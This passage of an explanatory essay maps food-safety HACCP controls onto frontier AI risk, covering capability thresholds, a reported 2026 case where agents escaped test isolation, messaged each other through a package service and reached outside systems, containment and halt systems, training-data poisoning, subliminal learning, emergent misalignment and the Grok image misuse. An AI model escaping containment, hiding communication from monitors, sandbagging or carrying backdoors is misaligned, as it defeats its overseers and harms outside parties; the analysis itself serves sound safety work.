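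A model may also underperform on purpose. OpenAI calls this sandbagging and listed it as a research focus in *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) calls methods for anticipating misuse immature, particularly for models whose abilities depend on prompting, tools and the software around them.

A developer that hosts its model can repeat its tests when a new tool or prompting method appears, and tighten its safeguards if the results are worse. If it publishes the weights instead, it has to allow in advance for everything other people may do to them for as long as copies exist. The juice rule requires a treatment to hold through the product's shelf life, but published weights have no comparable time limit.

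### Capability thresholds and critical limits

Developers use capability thresholds to turn test results into decisions. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its main policy on severe risks, sets two. A model that reaches the High threshold could amplify existing routes to severe harm and needs adequate safeguards before deployment. A model that reaches the Critical threshold could open unprecedented routes to severe harm and needs adequate safeguards during development as well.

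A capability threshold describes how dangerous the model could be without safeguards, so it belongs in HACCP's hazard analysis, even though it looks like a critical limit. A critical limit is used to check that a control is working. The dairy's thermometer, for example, shows whether the heater is working, whatever the number of bacteria in the milk. The counterpart to 72 °C would be a limit on the safeguard, such as the largest share of a fixed set of attack requests that may get through.

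In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the published frameworks of twelve companies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. In their view, a good framework requires a stated, measurable level of control once measured risk reaches a stated level, and the company pauses if it can't achieve that control. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, and their thresholds often used words such as "severe" without a measurable condition.

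Dangerous capabilities are hardest to measure in biology. In its governance framework, OpenAI places a model in the second of three tiers for biological and chemical weapons if the model gives a novice "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. Nobody can test this directly, because the experiment would require novices to make a real weapon. For cyberattacks, testers can run a model against real software in an isolated copy of a network. The top cyber tier includes models that can produce working exploits for unknown flaws in "many" hardened critical systems without human help, but OpenAI does not say how many. It describes the final decision on any threshold as a "holistic judgment".

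The response to a crossed threshold is also less definite than in a dairy, where milk that is too cool goes back to the heater. In June 2025, as its models approached the High level for biology, OpenAI set out plans for stronger safeguards, wider testing, work with outside experts and extra security. In 2026, Astra became the first model to cross the Critical threshold. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported in August that the company could not rule out that level, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed on 1 September that the model had reached it. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

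Two days later OpenAI released the model to the public with protections that its *Safety overview* (2026) describes as significantly stronger. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI had already said only a small group of testers would get the most advanced cybersecurity features. Crossing the highest threshold therefore changed the terms of the release but did not prevent it.

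A dairy likewise accepts raw milk that may be contaminated because it will heat the milk, but it also has proof that the heating works. OpenAI commits not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, but its governance framework does not define "acceptable" numerically. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders approve or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees them. A dairy manager does not have similar freedom to lower the heating temperature to 69 °C.

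Some judgement is reasonable, since models change every few months and there are no decades of experiments behind them. OpenAI also adds a safety margin by sometimes treating a model as over a threshold when it can't rule that out, much as the FDA's advisers added a hundredfold margin to the juice standard. Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural in a young field, but they calculate that a company adopting each best practice found among the twelve would score 54%, so developers could be a good deal more specific. Several frameworks also measure risk relative to competitors, which could let those developers all loosen their controls together without breaking their own rules, just as dairies could all lower their temperatures if each set its own by the others'.

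These scores describe documents from 2025, which may differ from what companies do. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI has since begun to rewrite its safety rules. Most of the twelve frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" for drastic steps like pausing development. In 2026 OpenAI did pause, because of something its models had done before release.

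### Hazards before release

In July 2026 OpenAI ran an internal cybersecurity test with reduced safeguards to see the full extent of its models' abilities. The models got past the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, the model hub. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* adds that nobody had instructed the agents to target Hugging Face. The agents were supposed to be cut off from one another, but they left each other messages by writing files to an internal service for software packages, and they reached the internet through the same service.

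The test for a dangerous capability had become a source of the hazard. To avoid this, food scientists who test a process with live *Salmonella* keep the bacteria away from the production line.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited this incident in August, along with the early evidence about Astra. The company paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on the latest model it planned to release for two weeks. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold and tightened security. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the new measures proved insufficient within weeks.

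On 20 September an agent working on a training task that involved search found a gap in the controls on DNS, the system that matches internet names to addresses, and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for about two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. In HACCP terms, this was a failure of corrective action, since the monitoring had worked.

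OpenAI suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. It investigated the cause and added blocks at two independent layers. TechSpot reports that the company also decided to start a new training run rather than resume training the model involved. These steps all count as corrective action in HACCP.

By late October, OpenAI had said that frontier models would have no internet access during training (Campbell, 2026, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes the wider system, and 日本時事新聞 gives the details. A sandbox limits what the model may do, a virtual machine separates the job from the underlying computer, and a network boundary cuts the whole cluster off from the internet. Teams of OpenAI's strongest models continually try to break through these barriers.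 The company monitors everything its frontier models produce in research, and if one reaches the internet, the system automatically alerts security staff and stops the job.

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes the central system that carries out the halt. The system stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. It acts on the servers that run the model, so it works even if a researcher has not written a stop function into a program. The delay occurs because those servers briefly store the permission to run, and OpenAI is working to eliminate it. If Control Room breaks down, the models also stop. Dairy engineers apply the same principle to the valve on a pasteuriser, which returns milk to the heater if the power fails.

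This is much closer to a critical limit than a capability threshold is, because either the model has reached the internet or it has not, and the company has fixed the response beforehand. But the 35 seconds are counted from the decision to stop. If detection took 15 minutes again, the model would be online for all of that time, and the halt would make up less than 4% of the total delay. Faster detection would therefore save far more time than a faster halt. The halt also cannot recall a message already sent to an outside server, whereas milk that is too cool is still in the pipe when the valve turns. The network boundary therefore has to keep the model offline, and the halt limits the damage when the boundary fails.

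OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in late September, argues that developers should have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It treats full safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments about a system's risk, as a long-term goal. The most useful evidence would be validation in the HACCP sense, which here means proof that the barriers hold against the model now in training. That model may be better at finding gaps than the models used to test the barriers.

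### Safeguards and the security of the weights

OpenAI lets its staff use a model in their ordinary work before releasing it to the public. By then the model can reach the internet, the company's internal messages and its source code, so isolation no longer protects much. OpenAI relies instead on the model's trained behaviour, on monitoring, and on classifier programs that detect and block help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. It configures these classifiers the same way for staff as for the public.

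After release, OpenAI also searches for misuse across accounts, and it offers some stronger capabilities only to people it has vetted, through its Daybreak programme for cyber defence and its Rosalind model for the life sciences. Vetting suits cyber skills particularly well, because filtering would take them away from defenders too, but someone has to check each applicant. Screening everyone else will also produce errors, and Axios reports that OpenAI warned Astra's safeguards might flag legitimate work.

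Anyone who has the weights can run the model without the classifiers and train away its refusals. The safeguards under hosted access therefore depend on the security of the weights. OpenAI encrypts them, requires more than one person to approve access, and logs who gets it. A cloud provider that hosts the model also has a copy to protect. OpenAI has proposed that governments require developers, hosts, deployers and users to secure the systems they control. This matches the principle that the firm carrying out a step should hold the control for that step.

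Theft of the weights would turn a hosted model into an open one without anyone having judged it fit for open release. Securing the weights does not prevent distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on the original's answers. The host has to look for signs of distillation in the pattern of requests it receives.

### The release decision and the five-part test

OpenAI requires a safety review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before public release. Each review covers the safeguards as well as the model. A developer can later revise its decision to release a hosted model, but it cannot withdraw weights once it has published them.

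The five-part test gives different results for the two kinds of release. The tables omit testing for dangerous capabilities because it fails the first condition in both cases. It supplies measurements for the other controls but removes no hazard by itself.

**Hosted access**

| Control | Reduces the hazard enough | No later step reliably can | Measurable limit | Timely correction | Survives later changes |
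|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering data | Perhaps for biology, unlikely for cyberattacks | No, the host can screen requests | Scores on stand-in questions | No, it needs new training | Resists fine-tuning, but search can undo it |
| Safeguards on the server | Only if trials against skilled attackers confirm it | Yes, the answer then leaves the server | Share of attack requests that get through | Yes, if screening comes before the answer goes out | Yes, while the host controls them and retests after updates |
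| Securing the weights | Yes, but only against theft | Yes, nobody can recall a stolen copy | Approvals and access logs | Only if an alarm stops the copying | Yes, until the first leak |
| Release decision | Only together with safeguards | No, the host can still restrict use | Weak, because it rests on judgement | Partly, the developer can withdraw the model | Needs review after each new tool or update |

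**Open weights**

| Control | Reduces the hazard enough | No later step reliably can | Measurable limit | Timely correction | Survives later changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering data | Perhaps for biology, unlikely for cyberattacks | No, the developer can still withhold the model | Scores on stand-in questions, before and after hostile fine-tuning | Only before publication | Resists fine-tuning, but search can undo it |
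| Safeguards trained into the model | Not against a determined user | No, the developer can still withhold the model | Share of attack requests that get through | Only before publication | No, fine-tuning can remove them |
| Securing the weights | Only until publication | No, the developer then chooses to publish | Approvals and access logs | Only before publication | No, publication ends it |
| Release decision | Yes, if the developer withholds a dangerous model | Yes, it is the last step the developer controls | Weak, because it rests on judgement | Only before publication | Yes, if the developer withholds the model and keeps it secure |

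Under hosted access, the best candidates for critical control points are the safeguards on the server and the security of the weights. Each depends on the other, and Codex treats two interdependent steps as critical control points together. A developer that runs its own servers is responsible for both. If a cloud provider runs them, the provider has to secure its copy of the weights, and the two companies should settle in their contract which of them screens requests and which can cut off a customer.

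For an open-weight model, the main control is the decision to release it, and that control has the vaguest limit of all. A developer that intends to publish the weights could improve the control by writing down the limit before testing begins. The limit should apply to the model after hostile fine-tuning, with search and other tools attached, because an attacker will use it in that form. Filtering the training data may help a model stay within such a limit for biology. If a model exceeds the limit for cyberattacks, the last option in the Codex decision tree is to change the product. The developer could publish a weaker model and keep the one with strong cyber skills on its own servers.

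## Misbehaviour inherited from a model or introduced by fine-tuning

A model with no dangerous capabilities can still give a patient bad advice, lie to a user or ignore its instructions. When a fine-tuned model does this, the fault may have come from the original model or the training data that the fine-tuner received, just as *Salmonella* can reach a biscuit maker in milk powder. Or the fine-tuner may have introduced it, as a dairy does when it pasteurises milk properly but then contaminates it with *Listeria* from a dirty filling machine.

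The biscuit maker can test the powder, heat it or change supplier. The dairy has to clean its own machine, and a certificate from the farm won't help. The medical-software firm in the hospital example is in both positions, because it takes a general model from a developer and then trains it on old hospital records.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Firms often copy a model's abilities cheaply through distillation, in which a "student" model learns from examples written by a "teacher" model. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a student can also acquire traits that never appear in the examples, an effect known as subliminal learning.

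Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure. The researchers instruct the teacher to favour an animal, such as the owl, and ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard answers that contain anything except numbers. They then fine-tune the student on the remaining lists, without the instruction about the animal, and ask it to name its favourite animal.

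Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026) reports that Cloud and colleagues used GPT-4.1 as the teacher model. The student models named the teacher's favourite animal or tree more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% for students of a teacher with no favourite. The effect also appeared when the teacher generated computer code instead of numbers.

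The researchers tested a harmful trait as well as the harmless preference for owls, using a teacher that gave malicious answers. Scientific American's *Student AIs pick up unexpected traits from teachers through subliminal learning* reports that they removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911, but the students still became more likely to give unethical and dangerous answers. Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy suspects that the filters missed some meaningful references to the teacher's traits. Cloud replies that even the model that wrote the numbers can't identify the ones that go with a trait better than chance.

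Later work supports Cloud by showing how meaningless numbers could carry a trait. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found that instructing the teacher to love an animal shifts its internal activations in a particular direction, and that training the student on the teacher's numbers shifts the student's activations in nearly the same direction. When they removed that shift from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, almost all of the effect on the student disappeared. The shift affects the choice of digits differently in each model, which would explain why the trait mainly passes between copies of the same model.

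The effect is also fragile. Nief and colleagues fine-tuned a small open model with LoRA, a common method that trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. Transfer was strongest with a moderate number of added parameters and disappeared when they trained the whole model. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes each conversation. The original model named the wolf in 8.9% of its answers. After fine-tuning, it did so in 50.4% when tested with the system prompt used in training, but in only 12.9% when tested without one.

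Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is an unstable way to pass on behaviour. That is less reassuring for a medical-software firm, because it would normally use the same system prompt in training and on the wards. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably when fine-tuning through OpenAI's servers. A firm that uses those servers also doesn't know which training method it is using, because OpenAI does not publish the details.

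The student may also acquire a different trait from the one its teacher had. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) tested 30 favourite colours and found that a teacher sometimes raised the student's preference for another colour more than for the teacher's own favourite. A firm that tested the student only for the teacher's known fault could therefore miss a different fault that the student had acquired. However, favourite colours are very simple traits, a limitation that Cloud and colleagues also acknowledge in their own study.

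Commercial models can inherit more complicated habits. In *why do naive sft filters for safety properties fail*, an informal research update, Google DeepMind's interpretability team traced some oddities of the company's Gemini models, including a tendency to doubt that the year was 2026 and a tendency to resort to blackmail in a contrived test. The team took a version of Gemini 3 Flash from before its assistant training and trained it on 10,000 prompts from Olmo, an open research model. Both habits appeared when a larger Gemini model had written the answers, but not when the answers came from the models that Olmo's makers had used.

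The team then tried to remove the habits by filtering. When it dropped the 734 prompts whose answers mentioned a date, the confusion about dates hardly changed. When it kept those prompts but took the answers from the other models, the confusion went away. The same happened for blackmail with 540 prompts that involved role-play. Subliminal learning is an unlikely explanation because the two Gemini models did not start from the same parameters, and the team has not established the cause. Even so, a fine-tuner that finds an unwanted habit in examples written by a model should consider replacing that model before spending money on a better filter.

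### A few hundred poisoned documents

Someone may also put a fault into the training data on purpose. A common form is a backdoor, which makes the model misbehave only when a prompt contains a trigger, such as an odd phrase. Developers collect much of their training text from the public web, where an attacker can publish or edit pages.

Earlier researchers assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the training text, which would make large models hard to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and added 100, 250 or 500 documents to the training data that were designed to make the model produce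 gibberish after a trigger.

The backdoor did not work with 100 documents, but with 250 it worked at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For a model with 13 billion parameters, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

Inspecting a sample of the text is impractical at that level. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens (words or pieces of words). If the clean ones were about as long, the largest models were trained on about 155 million documents, of which about one in 620,000 was poisoned. By the formula used for the dairy's cartons, an inspector who read 10,000 randomly chosen documents would have a 98% chance of finding no poisoned ones. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, the inspector would need to read about 1.9 million.

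Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo on data that included poisoned examples meant to make the models answer harmful requests whenever the trigger was present. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the result with Llama. In this respect, poisoned data are more like live bacteria, which can multiply, than a chemical residue, which becomes harmless when diluted enough. Without the trigger, the models behaved normally and did about as well on standard tests as models trained on clean data.

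These experiments do not show that 250 web pages are enough to poison a finished commercial model. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour to teach, and more complicated ones may need more examples. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether a backdoor planted in the first stage of training survives the later stages that turn the raw model into an assistant. In a related experiment, a backdoor that made the model switch from English to German slowly weakened as they continued training on clean text. Even so, a fine-tuner that receives the finished model has no list of triggers to try and no practical way to guess them.

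### Safeguards that harmless training weakens

The medical-software firm can also make a model less safe by fine-tuning it on harmless data. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues reported that fine-tuning could weaken a model's safeguards even when the customer didn't intend it. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) cites their work and several later studies for the finding that as few as 100 harmless examples can severely degrade safety. Programs that screen training data for toxic content don't help, because the data contains none.

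*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) describes a case where a model became less safe after training on school mathematics problems. It also mentions an attempt to identify which harmless examples reduce safety most, and the worst were those with lists, bullet points or mathematical formats. Discharge summaries are full of lists of drugs and diagnoses, so the firm can't assume they are safe to train on just because their content is harmless.

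*Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compared medical models with the general models they were built from. The UltraMedical models were consistently safer than their originals. Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe were less safe, and the result for MedGemma depended on the size of the model. A likely reason for the declines is that training on clinical questions rewards a model for answering, which can weaken its tendency to refuse. The UltraMedical result suggests that a firm can avoid this loss of safety, but only if it sets out to do so and checks the result.

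Fine-tuning can partly undo the developer's treatment of the model, so pasteurised milk is a slightly misleading comparison. A dirty filling machine adds new bacteria to the milk, but it doesn't bring back the ones that the heater killed.

### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning on bad data can change a model's behaviour well beyond the subject of that data. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered this in 2025 and called it emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) describes the training set as 6,000 requests for Python code with answers that contained security flaws. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on these examples and then asked it questions unrelated to programming. The model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice.

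Roughly 20% of GPT-4o's responses were misaligned, compared with about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1, according to *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026). Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) recount in *Conditional misalignment* that two comparison groups of models helped to narrow down the cause. One group was trained on secure answers to the same requests. The other was trained on the same flawed code, but the users in its examples had requested it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class. Neither group became broadly misaligned in the original tests, so flawed code was not enough by itself. Betley and colleagues suggested that the model had to learn to give flawed code to people who had not asked for it.

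Fine-tuning on bad medical advice has a similar effect. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) tested a model fine-tuned on such advice with 168 questions on other subjects, each asked eight times. Of the 1,344 answers, 360 (26.8%) were misaligned. The rate was 34.5% for a model fine-tuned on bad financial advice and 27.3% for one fine-tuned on bad sports advice.

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI produced the effect by training models on wrong answers in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. Correct answers in the same fields did not cause it. Subtly wrong answers had a slightly stronger effect than absurd ones, and human reviewers are less likely to notice them.

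They also mixed good and bad examples in different proportions. In health, mild misalignment appeared when 25% of the answers were subtly wrong, while for code it took 75% insecure examples. A hospital's old letters are unlikely to be wrong that often. The letters were also written by people, and Wang and colleagues found that ordinary human-written data caused broad misalignment only in special cases, such as when the original model was already slightly misaligned. So the firm's risk from its own archive is probably much smaller than the headline rates. It would be larger if the firm had another model write thousands of practice letters and nobody checked them.

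### Causes and remedies

Wang and colleagues looked for the cause inside GPT-4o with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activity down into separate features, many of which people can interpret. One feature was most active on passages in which morally dubious characters speak. Strengthening it made the original model misaligned, and suppressing it in the misaligned models reduced their misalignment. Their explanation is that the original training text contains many kinds of character, and that fine-tuning on bad answers strengthens the kind who would give them, including that character's other bad habits.

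*Knowingly Wrong* (2026) proposes a more specific cause, which is training a model on answers that conflict with what it would otherwise treat as true. If that is right, the medical-software firm should worry most about old letters that omit an allergy clearly recorded in the notes, because the notes give the model the correct information. Nobody appears to have tested how many such letters it would take to cause misbehaviour.

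A small amount of further training can appear to repair a misaligned model. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and trained it on 120 examples of secure code, which lowered its misalignment score to 0.1%. A similar amount of correct health advice lowered the score to 0.5%, so the good examples did not have to come from the same field as the harmful ones.

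Prevention during training also helps. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) compared several methods and preferred mixing carefully chosen safety examples into the customer's data, which cut misalignment by about 95% on average. That is a 1.3-log reduction in the juice rule's terms. The same reduction in the 26.8% rate for bad medical advice would leave about one misaligned answer in 75.

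A stranger remedy is to add an instruction requesting the bad behaviour to every training example, then leave it out when people use the model. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reports that training with the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow bad habit also misbehaves elsewhere. The model still learned the narrow habit, such as writing insecure code.

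Dubiński and colleagues then showed that several of these remedies can hide the fault instead of removing it. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. On the usual test questions, fewer than 0.4% of the answers were misaligned, even when insecure code made up 90% of the data. But when the prompt asked for the answers to be formatted as code, a model trained on data with only 20% insecure code gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time.

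In another experiment, one in five recipes in the training data was for a poisonous fish dish, and the rest were harmless recipes without fish. The model gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time when the user was bored on a fishing trip, but none when the user was bored on a road trip.

Repair and inoculation both left misbehaviour that certain prompts could still trigger. After 10,000 good examples, a GPT-4o model trained on insecure code gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but still gave them 0.41% of the time when prompted in the coding format. Models inoculated with the "evil assistant" prompt misbehaved again under some innocent system prompts, including an instruction to be honest. The remedies were still worth having because they generally lowered the rate of misbehaviour even under such prompts.

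Wang and colleagues used ordinary test questions to get both their repair results and the proportions in their mixing experiments, so both may be too optimistic. Suppose one ward's old letters regularly left out allergies while the other wards' letters were good. A model trained on all of them might write sound summaries for most patients but unreliable ones whenever the notes resembled that ward's. The firm should therefore report its test results for each ward separately.

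### What each firm can find out

A fine-tuner that has never seen the original training data can still compare the model before and after fine-tuning. The comparison shows what fine-tuning changed, at least on the questions tested, but it can't reveal an inherited fault that appears equally in both versions.

With open weights, the firm can also examine the model's internal activity. Wang and colleagues found that a feature linked to dubious characters became more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad, even though tests of the model's answers still showed 0% misalignment. The feature's activity distinguished all of their aligned models from all of their misaligned ones, although they already knew what kind of fault they were looking for. *Knowingly Wrong* describes a related method, in which researchers measure how strongly each dataset would push a model towards an unwanted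 trait and flag suspicious data before training.

*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) uses only the change in a student model's weights to identify traits it has acquired, without the data that caused them. This requires the weights of both the student and the original model, so a firm that downloads a modified model without knowing which model it was made from can't use the method, and neither can most customers of a hosted model.

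Unless it discloses them, only the developer knows which websites it collected, how it filtered them and whether another model wrote part of the training data. Without that disclosure, no one else can check whether the developer used a source later found to be poisoned. Under hosted fine-tuning, the developer also knows the training method and can examine the model's internal features. But as Williams and colleagues point out, a developer probably cannot predict the risks of every modification its customers might make.

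Firms can pass some of this knowledge along in provenance records, which document where a model and its data came from. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2025) recommends a manifest that lists each source of original training data and fine-tuning data, with its version, origin, checksum, contents and any processing. It also recommends that firms cryptographically sign each saved version of a model and check the signature before the next stage of training.

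A model hub is a natural place to keep such records, because many firms pass their files through it. For each model, it could store the checksum, the signer's identity, a link to the parent model and the data manifest. Given the findings on inherited traits, it could also store the name and version of any model that wrote training examples. A fine-tuner could then avoid examples written by a relative of the model it is training. This would reduce subliminal learning, although Google DeepMind's results show that traits can also pass between models that started out differently. The links to parent models would also let the hub warn the owners of every descendant when someone finds a fault in the parent.

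The hub can verify a checksum or a signature itself, but it can't verify that an uploader has listed every dataset. Even an honest uploader may not know that a dataset is poisoned. A backdoored model can carry a valid signature because signing a model, like sealing a juice tanker, doesn't check what is already inside.

### The five-part test for the medical-software firm

The table shows how the test applies to four possible controls on the discharge-summary model. In the third row, we assume that the firm holds back any version that fails the tests.

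| Control | Reduces the hazard enough | No later step reliably can | Measurable limit | Timely correction | Survives later changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provenance records | No, but they help the firm avoid suspect models and data | No, the firm can still test the model | Every file has a valid signature and a named source | Yes, if the firm checks before training | Only if each later firm adds its own changes |
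| Screening the training data | For visible errors; not for hidden signals or rare poison | No, the firm can still test the model | Share of faulty letters in a random sample | Yes, before training | No, later training can bring in new faults |
| Repeat testing after modification, with a hold on release | For faults the tests bring out; not for unknown triggers | Yes, for most faults other than missing allergies | Failure rates compared with the original model | Yes, before release | Only until someone changes the model or its instructions |
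| Developer's screening of hosted fine-tuning | Partly, since defences leave some misalignment | No, the firm can test the result | Share of deliberately bad training sets that get through | Yes, before the customer receives the model | Only while the model stays on the server and nobody retrains it |

Repeat testing is the best candidate for a critical control point, but only for faults that the firm's own fine-tuning introduces. The medical-software firm should be responsible for it, since it makes the change and knows how hospitals will use the product. This applies whether or not the modification is large enough to count as a new model in law. The later check against the patient's allergy list still matters, but it can detect only missing allergies, and would not reveal that the model had begun to recommend dangerous doses.

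The firm should run the original model and the fine-tuned one on the same questions, with the exact format, system prompt and kinds of notes that the hospital will use. It should add questions from outside medicine, because emergent misalignment often shows up there. To have a 95% chance of seeing a fault that affects 0.41% of answers, the rate that remained in the repaired GPT-4o model, the firm would need about 730 answers of the kind in which the fault occurs. One run of the test is not enough because, according to *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, results vary more after fine-tuning.

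Data screening comes earlier and takes little effort. If the firm compares 300 randomly chosen letters with the patients' notes and finds no errors, probably fewer than 1% of the letters in the archive are faulty, well below the 5% at which Wang and colleagues saw their first internal warning sign. The firm should also check each ward separately, for the reason given above. A sample of 300 letters from the whole hospital may include only a few from a small ward.

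The developer's screening matters most when the developer hosts the fine-tuning. Screening the firm's data for offensive content will not catch much, because wrong medical advice and seemingly harmless lists contain nothing offensive. The developer can do more by checking the model's internal features after training and by mixing safety examples into the training data. *In-Training Defenses* cautions that a defence applied to every customer by default may give disappointing results on unusual tasks, so the developer should tell the firm which defences it has used. With open weights, the developer does not screen the fine-tuning, so the firm has to do this work itself.

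For inherited faults, the position is less satisfactory:

| Source of the fault | Main control | Who should hold it | What may still get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor or unwanted trait in the original model | Selecting and cleaning the training data, then testing the model | Developer | Backdoors with an unknown trigger |
| Unwanted trait in examples written by another model | Choosing a different teacher | Medical-software firm | Traits that nobody has noticed in the new teacher |
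| Errors in the hospital's old letters | Screening the letters, with the hospital's help | Medical-software firm | Errors that are also in the patients' notes |
| Weakened safeguards or emergent misalignment | Repeat testing with a hold on release | Medical-software firm, with the developer's defences if it hosts the training | Faults that appear only in situations the firm did not test |

The software firm has no reliable way to remove a well-hidden backdoor from the original model. The developer is in a better position, but it can't read 155 million documents either, and it has no equivalent of pasteurisation that would make the contents of the data irrelevant. That leaves the last option in the Codex tree, changing the product. The software firm could copy drug names and doses from the patient's record, as it could the allergy list, let the model fill in only certain other fields, and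 prevent it from sending anything by itself. A triggered backdoor could then no longer change a prescription, although it could still spoil a summary.

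## Misuse after deployment and the deployer's controls

A model can work as its makers intended and still cause harm because of the person using it. Misuse here means that a user turns a product to a harmful purpose against the deployer's wishes. For example, a hospital clerk might use discharge-summary software to forge a letter that gets him opioids. If the hospital's managers rely on the same software to decide which patients to send home first, the problem is instead an unsuitable use, one for which nobody designed or tested the product.

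The hospital can catch the clerk because it issued his login and can see what he asks for. It cannot easily police its own managers, so a check on unsuitable uses has to come from outside, such as from the software firm's contract or a regulator. An outside check is also needed when the deployer means to do harm. A company that sells an app for undressing people in photographs does not want to stop its customers from using it for that purpose.

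### What a deployer can do

Against the clerk, the hospital has six main controls:

- User checks: it gives accounts only to staff who write or sign summaries, and ties each account to a named person.
- Permissions for tools and data: the software opens only the records of patients on the user's own ward.
- Human approval: a doctor who did not request the letter has to sign it.
- Usage monitoring: the hospital logs requests and looks for odd ones, such as letters for patients it never admitted.
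- Suspension: it can block the clerk's account or switch the product off.
- Incident reporting: it tells the software firm, the pharmacy and perhaps the police what happened.

Unlike monitoring, permissions don't depend on anyone noticing the misuse. In *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities*, a risk framework for organisations that use AI agents, Khoo, Foo and Lee (2025) value access controls partly because these contain the damage when something else fails. Monitoring stops misuse only if the deployer then suspends access, just as the dairy's thermometer keeps underheated milk out of the supply only if the valve diverts it.

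### Sexual images made with Grok

In late December 2025, people began using Grok, an AI chatbot, to turn photographs of women and children into sexual images without their consent. xAI, which develops Grok, and X Corp., which runs the social network X, have been sister companies since March 2025.

The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026) reports that X Corp. provided the version of Grok built into X. xAI ran the standalone app and website, as well as the @Grok account, which answered users in public threads on X. So xAI, the developer, deployed two of the three versions itself, and its sister company X Corp. deployed the third.

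The New York Times (2026) conservatively estimated that 1.8 million of Grok's posts, at least 41% of the total, contained sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about three million sexualised images over 11 days, including some 23,000 of children. The group did not look at the prompts, so its figure includes both altered photographs of real people and pictures made from text alone (Engadget, *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*).

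The companies' response was slow for firms that controlled the whole chain:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 23–24 December | xAI adds a button that lets users edit images on X with Grok |
| 28 December | The companies learn of the misuse and begin to investigate |
| 8 January | xAI blocks such requests to the @Grok account and limits its image generation to paying users |
| 14 January | xAI extends the block to the other two versions |

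The block therefore took 11 days to reach the public account and 17 to reach the rest. By the campaign group's average, Grok was producing about 270,000 sexualised images a day. xAI ran the servers, so it could have switched off image editing on 28 December and then worked on a better filter, just as a dairy diverts the milk before looking for the fault.

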